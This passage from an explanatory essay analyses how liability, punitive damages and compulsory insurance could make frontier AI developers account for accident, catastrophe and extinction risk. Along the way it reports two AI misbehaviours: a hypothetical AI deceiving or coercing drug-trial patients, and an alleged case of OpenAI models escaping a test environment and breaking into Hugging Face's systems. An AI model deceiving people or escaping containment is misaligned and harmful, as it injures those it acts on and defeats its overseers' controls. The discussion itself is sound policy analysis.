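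Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth raises real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries. In an earlier post, they noted that 30- to 50-year rates were low, so either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brought new goods that people badly wanted, for example, money could stay valuable and people might keep saving.

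Interest rates could also rise because households compete for wealth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI transfers workers' income to whoever controls it, and that richer households will control more of it. Households therefore compete to be wealthy when AI arrives. In the baseline, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

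Even if investors knew the extinction risk exactly, interest rates would be a poor deterrent. The 1 in 100,000 risk in the example release would add only 0.001 percentage points to the rate, and the developer would pay no more than any other borrower, including hospitals and house buyers.

Share prices have a similar weakness. Chow and colleagues find that AI's overall effect on them is ambiguous, because faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. Extinction risk lowers the share prices of all companies, whichever one causes the danger.

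Suppose investors value the release's $5 billion yearly profit at 25 times that amount, or $125 billion, which corresponds to a 4% discount rate after allowing for growth. Raising the rate to 4.001% to account for the extinction risk would cause a one-time drop in value of about $31 million. The same risk costs Americans $34 billion every year. Selling the company's shares would not protect investors from extinction, so they have little reason to demand a larger discount.

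### Too much risk or too little

A missing hedge can lead to too much risk or too little, depending on who decides on a release. For example, an AI with no risk of disaster might bring its developer and users $10 billion in a year, but expose 30 million workers, who each consume $40,000, to a 1% chance of losing half their consumption that year. The average loss is $200 a worker, or $6 billion in total.

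If the workers could buy insurance at a fair price, the winners could pay them $6 billion for the premiums and still be $4 billion better off. Without insurance, a worker with a risk aversion of 2 would need about $390 in advance to accept the gamble, for a total of $11.8 billion, which is more than the winners gain. A planner who could not create the insurance would therefore reject the AI. But the developer owes the workers nothing and would release it, so the missing hedge leads to too much risk.

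Now suppose the winners gain $15 billion. They could pay the workers $11.8 billion in advance and everyone would be better off, even without insurance. But if the workers could veto the AI and nobody had promised to pay them, they would block it, and society would take too little risk.

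## Making developers liable for harm

People injured by a machine can often sue its maker, though workers who lose income to a better machine usually cannot. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A company that expects to pay for its accidents will count those payments as a cost of the release, along with wages and computing power. It does not need to buy consent from 340 million people in advance, because courts decide after the harm occurs how much it owes.

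### Strict liability and negligence

The example release carries a 0.5% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, which the company could pay for in full. Under strict liability, it must pay whether or not it was careless, so it would pay an average of $100 million a year in damages. Suppose better monitoring costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of the accident. That would cut expected damages by $50 million a year, so the company would buy the monitoring, as the planner would.

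Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, they will require the monitoring. The company will again choose to spend $30 million on monitoring and owe nothing, rather than skip it and expect to pay $100 million.

The two rules can still lead to different decisions about the release itself. Even with monitoring, the accident does $50 million of harm in an average year. Leaving aside the two larger losses, the release costs society $80 million a year. The company bears all of that under strict liability but only $30 million under negligence, where the victims bear the other $50 million. If the release earned the company $60 million and benefited nobody else, the company would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability.

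Strict liability can also stop a release that is worth having. If users gained another $40 million, the total benefit of $100 million would exceed the $80 million cost. The company would still lose $20 million and would cancel the release unless it could charge users more.

### Damages that a company cannot pay

Courts cannot collect more than a company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects people and firms that are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages they owe. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the loss and A the company's assets. The planner chooses x to minimise

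x + p(x)·L.

Under strict liability, the company never pays more than A. If it cares only about its average profit, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(L, A),

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. When A is below L, the company takes too little care, because preventing an accident saves it only A. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all. It also takes up risky activities too readily, since it goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)·A, although the benefit should exceed x + p(x)·L. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

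The table applies the formula to the example release, with A at $100 billion.

| Class of loss | Chance each year | Most the company would pay | Expected harm per year | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurable accident | 0.5% | $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Survivable catastrophe | 0.05% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Extinction | 0.001% | nothing | $34 billion | nothing |
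| Total | | | $35.1 billion | $150 million |

Strict liability makes the company count $0.15 billion of the $35.1 billion, or about 0.4%. Its owners and employees also value their own risk of death at $10 million, so the release has to earn $160 million a year for the company to go ahead. It earns $5 billion, so liability does not prevent the release.

Liability gives the company just as weak an incentive to take precautions. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $25 million to the company. Reducing the size of the catastrophe may be worth nothing to the company. A precaution that cut the loss from $2 trillion to $200 billion would prevent $900 million of expected harm a year, but the company would still lose its entire $100 billion if the catastrophe happened.

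Negligence gives companies a somewhat stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe. Under strict liability, it would cut the company's expected payments from $50 million to $25 million, saving less than it costs. Under negligence, a company that took the precaution would owe nothing if the catastrophe happened anyway, so it would save the full $50 million. Shavell proves more generally that negligence can produce efficient care from companies whose assets are too small for strict liability to do so. But under either rule, the company would not take a precaution costing $60 million, even though it would be worth $500 million. Negligence also depends on courts knowing which precautions the company should have taken, and a careful company pays nothing for the risk that remains.

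Shavell considers several ways to deal with harm that exceeds a company's assets. The law could make parent companies or other related parties pay, but even if this made $500 billion available, the company and its backers would take into account only $350 million of the $35.1 billion. The law could also require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm every year but not for the disaster itself. The threat of prison can deter managers when damages cannot, although punishment is costly for society. Direct safety rules can require precautions, but a company that obeys them pays nothing for the harm that remains. Compulsory insurance would charge the company in advance, if insurers could price the risk and pay the claims.

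### Evidence from industrial pollution

No AI company has yet gone bankrupt after a catastrophe, so the best evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, cites environmental studies as strong evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. In one of the clearest tests, *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examined what happens when parent companies become harder to sue for their subsidiaries' pollution.

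Their test relies on *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision about who pays to clean up toxic sites. Before then, some federal appeals courts had held parent companies responsible more readily than others. The Supreme Court overruled those courts, which strengthened parents' protection in their regions and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared the change in plants' emissions between the two groups of regions. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a national economic boom.

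When parent companies had stronger protection from liability, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, which were least able to pay for a cleanup. They invested less in reducing pollution, and there was no sign that they produced more. *Discussion* (Sussman 2019), a commentary on an earlier version of the study, reports that pollution-reducing changes to production fell by 15% to 17%.

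The study therefore supports Shavell's prediction about care but not his prediction about the amount of activity. It concerns routine pollution, where a regulator can measure the harm every year, and the subsidiaries themselves remained liable. An AI company's response to a 1 in 2,000 risk could be much smaller or much larger than 9%.

The same legal protection could greatly reduce what an AI company expects to pay for harm. If the company behind the example release put it in a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, and courts could not make the parent pay, the expected payment would be $5 million a year for the accident and $0.5 million for the catastrophe. The company would then take into account $5.5 million a year instead of $150 million.

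### Adding the cost of catastrophes to smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed proposal for making AI developers pay for harm that courts could never collect on. He explained in Noema that if a disaster would bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it might be. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore suggests imposing punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, in cases where the company can still pay. This would "pull forward" the cost of catastrophes into those cases.

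Weil gives the example of an AI that runs a trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some become ill and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it suggests that the developer released an AI whose goals differed from the intended ones. A similar fault in a more capable AI might kill far more people. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk, even without the malice or recklessness that the law usually requires for them.

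His post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* includes a formula for each victim's award:

punitive damages = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm that courts could never make the company pay for. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the AI was expected to cause. The elasticity EP measures how much precautions against the victim's kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average elasticity for all compensable injuries. The elasticity is 1 if halving the chance of the injury also halves the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if it reduces that risk by only 10%. Awards are therefore higher for injuries where precautions do more to reduce the uninsurable risk.

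For the example release, take the accident as the only compensable harm, so EP/EA is 1. The company already expects to pay $50 million of the catastrophe's $1 billion yearly cost, which leaves $0.95 billion uncollected. The accident does $20 billion of harm but only $0.1 billion in an average year, so CP/CT is 200. The award would be

$0.95 billion × 200 = $190 billion,

on top of $20 billion in compensation. The company has only $100 billion. Including extinction raises N to $34.95 billion and the award to about $7 trillion.

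Weil's explanation of the formula also allows a much smaller award, because in one passage he describes CT as the harm that the AI has actually done. CT would then be $20 billion after the accident, and the victims would receive $35 billion in punitive damages, which the company could afford. But the company would pay this in only one year out of 200, so its expected cost would be $175 million a year instead of $35 billion, which would deter it very little. Dividing by expected harm instead of actual harm gives the right deterrent, but nobody could pay the award.

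The company can lose only $100 billion, however large the award, so punitive damages can raise the expected cost of the accident from $100 million a year to at most $500 million. Adding the $50 million for the catastrophe brings the company's expected cost to $550 million a year, or 1.6% of the total harm. That is nearly four times as much as without punitive damages, but still far below the release's $5 billion profit.

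The plan works better if the AI often causes small injuries, as it might in drug trials. To collect an average of $35 billion a year from a company with $100 billion, courts would need a compensable case in about one year out of three. If there were 1,000 small cases every year, courts would need to award only $35 million in punitive damages in each. A developer that faced such awards would cancel the example release.

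### Whether the same precautions prevent both

Weil's best reply to this arithmetic is that developers do not have to pay the full cost of extinction to be careful about it, because they may take many of the same precautions against small and large harms. Better monitoring, for example, might catch both an AI that deceives patients and one that plans far greater harm.

Suppose a precaution halves the chance of all three losses in the example release. It is worth $17.55 billion a year to society, but it saves the company $75 million under ordinary strict liability and $275 million under the largest collectable punitive damages. If it costs $200 million, the company would adopt it only with the punitive damages. Even if a precaution that halves the chance of the accident reduces the extinction risk by only a tenth, society gains $3.4 billion a year from the lower extinction risk alone.

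The overlap may also be absent in the cases that matter most. A company facing $500 million a year in expected damages for the accident would spend $400 million on a filter that prevented the accident but did nothing about extinction. With no accident, there would be no lawsuit in which to charge the company for the extinction risk. Weil recognises this problem and relies on the elasticities to reduce the reward for narrow fixes. But once an award exceeds the company's assets, the company gains nothing under the formula from choosing a fix that also reduces extinction risk. If a company with $100 billion in assets halved its extinction risk, the award would fall from $7 trillion to about $3.6 trillion, and the company would still lose the full $100 billion.

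Courts would also have to estimate N. Weil proposes that experts test a model for each possible route to disaster, estimating the probability that it could take the route and the probability that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum for N, because the experts will miss some routes. The legally relevant estimate is the one a reasonable developer would have made at the time of training or release, not what people believe after the accident. The range is still wide, since N for the example release is about $4.4 billion if the extinction risk is 1 in a million and about $341 billion if it is 1 in 10,000.

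Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks if warning events are unlikely. He also sees no practical way to hold a developer liable for making its rivals hurry. Tan's proposed charge on unsafe AI would address the race between developers more directly, but no developer could pay that in full either.

Weil nevertheless argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should have the leading role because it addresses the externality itself. He was responding to three writers who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived. One of them, Ramakrishnan (2026), has since argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the event is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse. Society depends heavily on developers to discover and understand the dangers of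 their own models, but a test that finds a danger can later be used as evidence against the company that ran it. Ramakrishnan would have governments or neutral experts check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

### When charging more than the harm is enough

Raising damages above the actual harm can be efficient when the extreme risk is modest and rises and falls with the ordinary risk. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024, published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026), Chen and Hua study products such as self-driving cars, where both the AI and the human user can make mistakes. (Yongmin Chen is not the Chen who studied hedging against a singularity.) The manufacturer chooses how much control to give the AI and how much to invest in its safety. The AI may also carry a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical.

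Suppose a higher level of autonomy adds $100 per car in expected harm from ordinary crashes, and $50 from a fault that could crash the whole fleet and bankrupt the manufacturer. If courts set damages equal to the harm from ordinary crashes, the manufacturer expects to pay only $100 of the $150 and gives the AI too much control. If they set damages at 1.5 times that harm, it expects to pay the full $150. Chen and Hua find that damages above actual harm can raise welfare in this way even if they reduce the manufacturer's safety research.

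The higher charge can also produce the right amount of safety research, as long as the research reduces the AI's risks in general. If it cuts both kinds of crash by 10%, society saves $15 per car, and so does the manufacturer, because its $150 bill for ordinary crashes falls by 10%. But if the research halves only the risk of the fleet-wide fault, society saves $25 and the manufacturer saves nothing, because its bill depends only on ordinary crashes.

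Chen and Hua prove that liability cannot achieve full efficiency when research targets the extreme risk, and conclude that regulation limiting that risk can do better. This is a serious problem for frontier AI because much of the most valuable research may concern dangers that never appear in ordinary accidents. The extra charge would also have to be much larger, at about 350 times the harm from the accident in the example release, compared with half the ordinary harm in the car example.

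### The insurance cost of strict liability

Strict liability appeals to many legal scholars because AI decisions are hard to explain, which makes it difficult to prove that a developer was careless. But Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many accident victims already have their own health or other insurance. If the developer also buys liability insurance for the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, because the developer raises prices to cover its premium.

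For example, suppose that an AI product injures 1% of its users, each of whom needs $50,000 of medical care. The expected harm is $500 per user. If nobody can prove negligence, health insurers cover this and add a loading of 10%, or $50, for a total cost of $550. Now suppose strict liability reduces the injury rate to 0.8%. The expected harm falls to $400 and the health insurers' loading to $40. But if lawyers and other costs add 50%, or $200, to the expected claims on the developer's policy, the total cost rises to $640. Each user is then $90 worse off, although the product is safer.

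Geistfeld's argument is strongest for everyday injuries. It is weaker against strict liability for a $2 trillion catastrophe, because liability would have little private insurance to duplicate, and none in the case of extinction. The argument therefore supports limiting strict liability to large losses rather than abandoning it.

*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) describes another problem with applying existing US product law to AI. A manufacturer is strictly liable for malfunctions, which include any failure of a product to work as the manufacturer intended. If a developer adds a filter to block harmful content, every harmful message that gets through could count as a malfunction, even if the filter stops 99% of them. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Under a general rule that developers pay for all the harm they cause, a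 filter would instead reduce the damages a developer owes.

### Bills and lawsuits in 2026

American lawmakers have proposals both to expand and to restrict developers' liability. On 24 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for US states, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. These thresholds would largely avoid Geistfeld's objection about everyday injuries.

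Several provisions would make more assets available to pay damages. If one company built a model and another modified it, victims could collect the full damages from either. The bill also covers parent companies that manage a developer's AI work day to day, which would make it harder to put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. Contracts could not shift the liability to customers. But passive investors would remain exempt, and the bill requires neither insurance nor a minimum level of assets. If two developers with $100 billion each were liable for the catastrophe in the example release, they would together take into account $100 million of its $1 billion yearly cost.

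The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill from February 2026, would instead reduce developers' liability. It covers cases in which a frontier model helps someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or acts by itself in a way that would be a crime for a human. If the result was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, the developer would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it and report its test results.

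OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI said that the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Weil called the exchange "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind.

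For the example release, the bill could reduce the company's expected liability from $150 million a year to zero. That would remove most of the company's reason to prevent the accident but would hardly change the gap for the larger losses, which ordinary liability barely covers. The bill was still in a Senate committee in April 2026. Illinois's governor instead signed a law on 6 July requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

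In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would let people sue AI developers for negligence or under strict liability. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Stone (2026) in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*. A House proposal would for three years override state laws on how companies build AI models, but would leave general consumer protection laws in place, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

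States are already suing OpenAI under existing law. In June 2026, Florida sued over ChatGPT on grounds that included negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). On 16 November, California sued over an attack in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls. It told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

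The attack resembles the cases Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but revealed a potentially much larger danger. California's claims would not make the defendants pay for that danger, though. They rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on them. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). About 700 AI agents allegedly took part in the attack. If a court treated each agent as a separate violation by both named OpenAI entities, the penalties for the attack would total $3.5 million.

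California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more. An injunction might affect the risk most directly, because a court could order safer testing before a larger accident happens, even if OpenAI could not afford to pay for the damage.

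## Setting a premium that changes developers' conduct

Damages do not deter a company that could never pay them, but it can pay an annual premium before anything goes wrong. If an insurer charged careful developers less than careless ones, caution would save developers money long before any case reached court. How well this works depends on which parts of the premium change with the developer's conduct.

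### The parts of a premium

For a rare and very large loss, a premium has four main parts:

premium = p(x)·C + r·K + U(x) + E.

Expected claims are p(x)·C, where x is again the cost of care, p(x) the chance of the loss and C the amount of cover. The insurer also needs capital, K, to pay a claim, and investors demand an extra return, r, for putting that money at risk. U(x) is a charge in case the insurer has underestimated p(x), and E is expenses such as staff and inspections.

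Suppose an insurer covers the $20 billion accident in the example release and holds the full $20 billion as capital, on which investors want an extra 5% a year. The insurer thinks the chance of the accident could be 0.75% instead of 0.5%, so it adds half of the expected claims to the premium. The table shows the yearly premium with and without the monitoring that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of the accident.

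| Part of the premium | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $50 million |
| Cost of capital | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Charge for unknown probabilities | $50 million | $25 million |
| Expenses | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $1,200 million | $1,125 million |

The total is 6% of the cover, which is not far-fetched. Cristian Trout reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers might ask for 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5%. (Trout works for a start-up in the AI insurance business, which did not fund the research.)

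Most of the premium is the cost of capital, which depends on how much the insurer might have to pay and hardly changes when the developer takes more care. A high premium can therefore discourage a developer from releasing a model while giving it little reason to make the model safer. In this example, the monitoring lowers the premium by $75 million, which is more than it costs, but prevents only $50 million of expected harm. The developer would therefore buy a precaution with the same effects for $60 million, even though it would cost more than the harm it prevented. A developer that let the insurer test its models might avoid much of the charge for unknown probabilities without making the models any safer.

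Compulsory cover for this accident would be wasteful. The company can pay $20 billion itself, so strict liability already gives it a $50 million incentive to buy the monitoring. The premium would exceed expected claims by $1.1 billion a year. Insurance is more useful for losses the company cannot pay.

### The condition for efficient care

For a loss L, the planner spends on care until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm:

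1 = −p′(x)·L,

where −p′(x) is the fall in the chance of the loss per extra dollar of care. Now suppose the company has assets A and cover C, which together do not exceed L, and the premium equals expected claims. The company spends on care until another dollar saves it only a dollar in premiums and expected damages:

1 = −p′(x)·(C + A).

The two conditions match only if C + A = L. One more dollar of care then lowers the company's premium and expected damages by as much as it lowers the expected harm to society. This requires that

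- the insurer can see the developer's care and adjusts the premium to it;
- cover and assets together reach the full harm;
- developers have to buy the cover, even if they would rather not;
- the insurer can pay the claim.

Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the chance of the $2 trillion catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.025%. It reduces society's expected loss by $500 million a year. The table shows how much the measure would save the company, which has $100 billion in assets, at four levels of cover.

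| Cover | Premium before the measure | Saving on the premium | Saving on expected damages | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $25 million | $30 million |
| $700 billion | $350 million | $175 million | $25 million | $200 million |
| $1.9 trillion | $950 million | $475 million | $25 million | $500 million |

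The company buys the measure only if its cover and assets together reach $800 billion, because 0.025% of $800 billion is $200 million. Cover of $20 billion, which Trout considers the limit of what one company can buy, makes almost no difference.

Unlike liability alone, cover of $700 billion would also reward precautions that limit the damage. If a precaution cut the loss from $2 trillion to $200 billion, the insurer would pay $600 billion less, so the premium would fall by $300 million a year, a third of what society would save.

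These premiums leave out the cost of capital. If an insurer had to hold $700 billion at an extra 5% a year, the capital alone would cost $35 billion, more than the release's $20 billion benefit. The company would cancel the release, and it would also cancel an otherwise identical one with no extinction risk, even though that one would bring $20 billion in benefits and cause only $1.1 billion in expected harm. With a profit of $5 billion, the company could afford the cover only if capital cost less than about 0.6% a year.

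An insurer could avoid this cost by holding too little capital, but that would move the judgment-proof problem from the developer to the insurer. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which allows for a failure about once in 200 years, and a 1 in 2,000 catastrophe is rarer than that. An insurer with $10 billion in capital could sell the $700 billion policy and expect to pay only $5 million a year, because the catastrophe would bankrupt it. It could undercut a sound rival that charged $350 million, and the $200 million measure would be worth only $2.5 million to it.

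### Compulsory cover

A company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against it, because the $350 million premium would cover damages that the company would otherwise never pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

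The requirement also encourages people to take care, if the insurer can observe how much they take. Reducing the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves the uninsured person $100 but lowers the premium on the $500,000 policy by $500. Earlier work, including a 1998 paper by Mattias Polborn, had found that compulsory cover can improve both care and decisions about whether to take up a risky activity. Shavell adds that it can also make those decisions worse. Someone with $8,000 in the bank who would gain $12,000 from an activity with an expected harm of $10,000 should go ahead, but cannot pay the $10,000 premium. The best requirement may therefore be for less than full cover.

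If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium stays the same whatever the policyholder does, and insurance makes people less careful, an effect called moral hazard. If the company behind the example release had full cover for the $20 billion accident at a fixed premium, the monitoring would save it nothing, compared with $50 million under liability alone. Paying the premium also leaves the policyholder with less to lose. For example, a person with $100,000 who spends $10,000 on cover has only $90,000 at stake. Weil would limit moral hazard by having the insurer pay only after the developer has lost all its assets.

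In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement does better than the best minimum asset requirement when insurers can observe how careful a company is. It can do worse when they cannot, because an asset requirement keeps the company's own money at stake. The best minimum asset requirement is less than the full harm, because a company whose assets fall just short of the full harm is almost as careful as it should be, and excluding it would prevent useful activity.

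Shavell assumes that insurers have no administrative costs and charge only expected claims, so a large capital charge would weaken the case for insurance. The ranking may also depend on whether care reduces the probability of the harm or its size. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework the model for precautions that reduce the size of the harm. They find that it can be best to completely ban people who could not pay for the harm.

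### The zero premium for extinction

No insurer would pay a claim after extinction, so expected claims from extinction are zero and a competitive insurer would charge nothing to cover it. An insurer that charged the $34 billion a year that the risk costs Americans would lose the customer to a rival that charged nothing and promised the same payments. A precaution that halved the extinction risk would therefore not lower the premium.

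Even perfect insurance would therefore leave most of the gap. If the company had full cover for the accident and the catastrophe, at a premium equal to expected claims, it would take into account $1.1 billion of the $35.1 billion in yearly harm, or about 3%. The release earns $5 billion, so the company would go ahead.

Insurance could still reduce the extinction risk indirectly. A precaution that halved all three risks would save the fully insured company $550 million a year, compared with $75 million under strict liability alone. But the insurer would have no reason to prefer this precaution to a cheaper one that prevented only the insured losses.

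### Evidence from Texas oil wells

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private cover for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based premiums on each driller's safety record and ability to pay for a clean-up. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large drillers responded. Large drillers could already pay for most damage, so the rule should have changed their conduct less.

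The results fit that prediction. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) charts Boomhower's data on violations of water-protection rules in the two years before and after the change. Violations by large drillers barely changed, while those by small drillers fell noticeably.

Part of the improvement came from small drillers with the worst environmental records leaving the market. Many small drillers also cut production. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, while some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. The rule therefore affected both how much risky activity took place and how carefully firms carried it out.

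Texas was a favourable case for insurers because they could look up a driller's past violations and the sums were modest. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Insurers can't judge an AI developer by its history of catastrophes, because it has none.

Later research also shows how firms can escape such rules. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that US firms are especially likely to transfer low-revenue wells to firms with lower revenue. The new owners produce similar amounts but are less likely to seal the wells. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes the same pattern in coal and gas, using 20 years of data on production and required financial guarantees. Regulators in those industries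 enforce clean-up rules less strictly when a firm is in trouble, because enforcement could bankrupt it and leave the clean-up to the state. Mother Jones (2025) reports that Texas still has more than 10,000 wells with no known owner to clean them up.

An AI developer could try something similar by moving a risky model to a company with few assets, unless that company also had to buy full cover. A government might also hesitate to enforce the rule against a developer that much of the economy depended on.

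### Whether insurers make firms more careful

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is the fullest attempt to work out when insurers do more good through their influence on customers than harm through moral hazard. It starts from the level of care that well-informed firms would take under a working liability system. Competition, possible bankruptcy and overconfidence usually push care below that level, and moral hazard lowers it further. Insurers can raise it again by inspecting customers, refusing to cover careless ones and paying for safety research. If these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, Trout calls the outcome a net regulatory effect. If firms were already taking the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse.

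A premium that changes developers' conduct could help most with rare, large accidents that harm people other than customers. Customers abandon a chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. People who lose power because an AI damaged the grid may never have been the developer's customers, so they may have no business to withdraw.

Trout concluded that bankruptcy was not the main cause of carelessness at AI companies, after expecting that it would be. A $20 billion liability might bankrupt some start-ups, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which has hundreds of billions in net assets. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

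This conclusion may hold for a $20 billion loss, but not for a $2 trillion one. Trout's argument shows that $20 billion of cover would do little about the bankruptcy problem at large companies, but it does not show that the problem is small.

The race for market share matters more in Trout's account. Developers also underinvest in safety research because rivals benefit from the results, and they risk the whole industry's reputation when they cut corners. An insurer that covered several developers could fund research that no single developer would pay for. If a $30 million study reduced expected claims from each of five developers by $10 million, their common insurer would pay for it because its expected claims would fall by $50 million.

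Trout concedes that fair premiums alone would not correct a race for first place, because firms would face the same trade-offs as before. Any improvement would have to come from other things insurers do, such as refusing to cover a developer that skips safety tests. An insurer can be strict because it has no stake in which of its customers wins.

Several conditions make insurers more likely to do this work:

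- They cover a few large companies, so inspecting each one is worth the cost. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
- The law makes clear who is liable, preferably without proof of negligence. Otherwise, insurers may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent harm.
- The insurer specialises in the industry. Trout finds the best record among mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders.
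- The insurer has few competitors, who might otherwise use its safety research to offer the same customers a lower price.

The last condition can backfire under a negligence rule, because courts often judge a company by industry practice. A monopoly insurer might oppose research that raised the standard of care, since its other customers would become easier to sue.

Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for airbags, and in one study, drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But another study linked car insurance itself to more careless driving. Some cyber insurers provide lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, so that nobody can use the findings to prove negligence. This reduces liability but makes the next attack more likely to succeed. Insurance for polluters seems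 to reduce large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it has sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.

Nuclear power is Trout's main model for AI. Since 1975, US plant operators have had to share one another's largest losses, but they pay only after an accident. Their liability insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they set up a mutual insurer and an inspection body only after it. The mutual now insures only members of the inspection body, and inspection results affect its premiums. Serious incidents have fallen more than tenfold, but federal regulators, who can revoke a plant's licence, deserve some of the credit.

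For AI, Trout recommends compulsory cover only for the few most advanced developers and only for specified catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Ideally, they would form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurers share the risk in a joint pool. Trout expects little from a broad requirement with limits of around $100 million, because insurers would wait for claims instead of studying the danger beforehand.

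The price of a $2 billion policy would have almost no effect on developers' conduct. Halving the chance of the catastrophe in the example release would reduce expected claims by $0.5 million a year, while halving the chance of the accident would reduce them by $5 million. The insurer would therefore have ten times as much reason to prevent the accident, although the catastrophe does ten times as much expected harm. Trout replies that safety efforts probably stop growing much once the possible damage is large enough, so a $2 billion loss might motivate an insurer nearly as much as a larger one. That would be enough if the same precautions prevented both events. Weil's plan for punitive damages also depends on this condition.

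### Estimating risks without past losses

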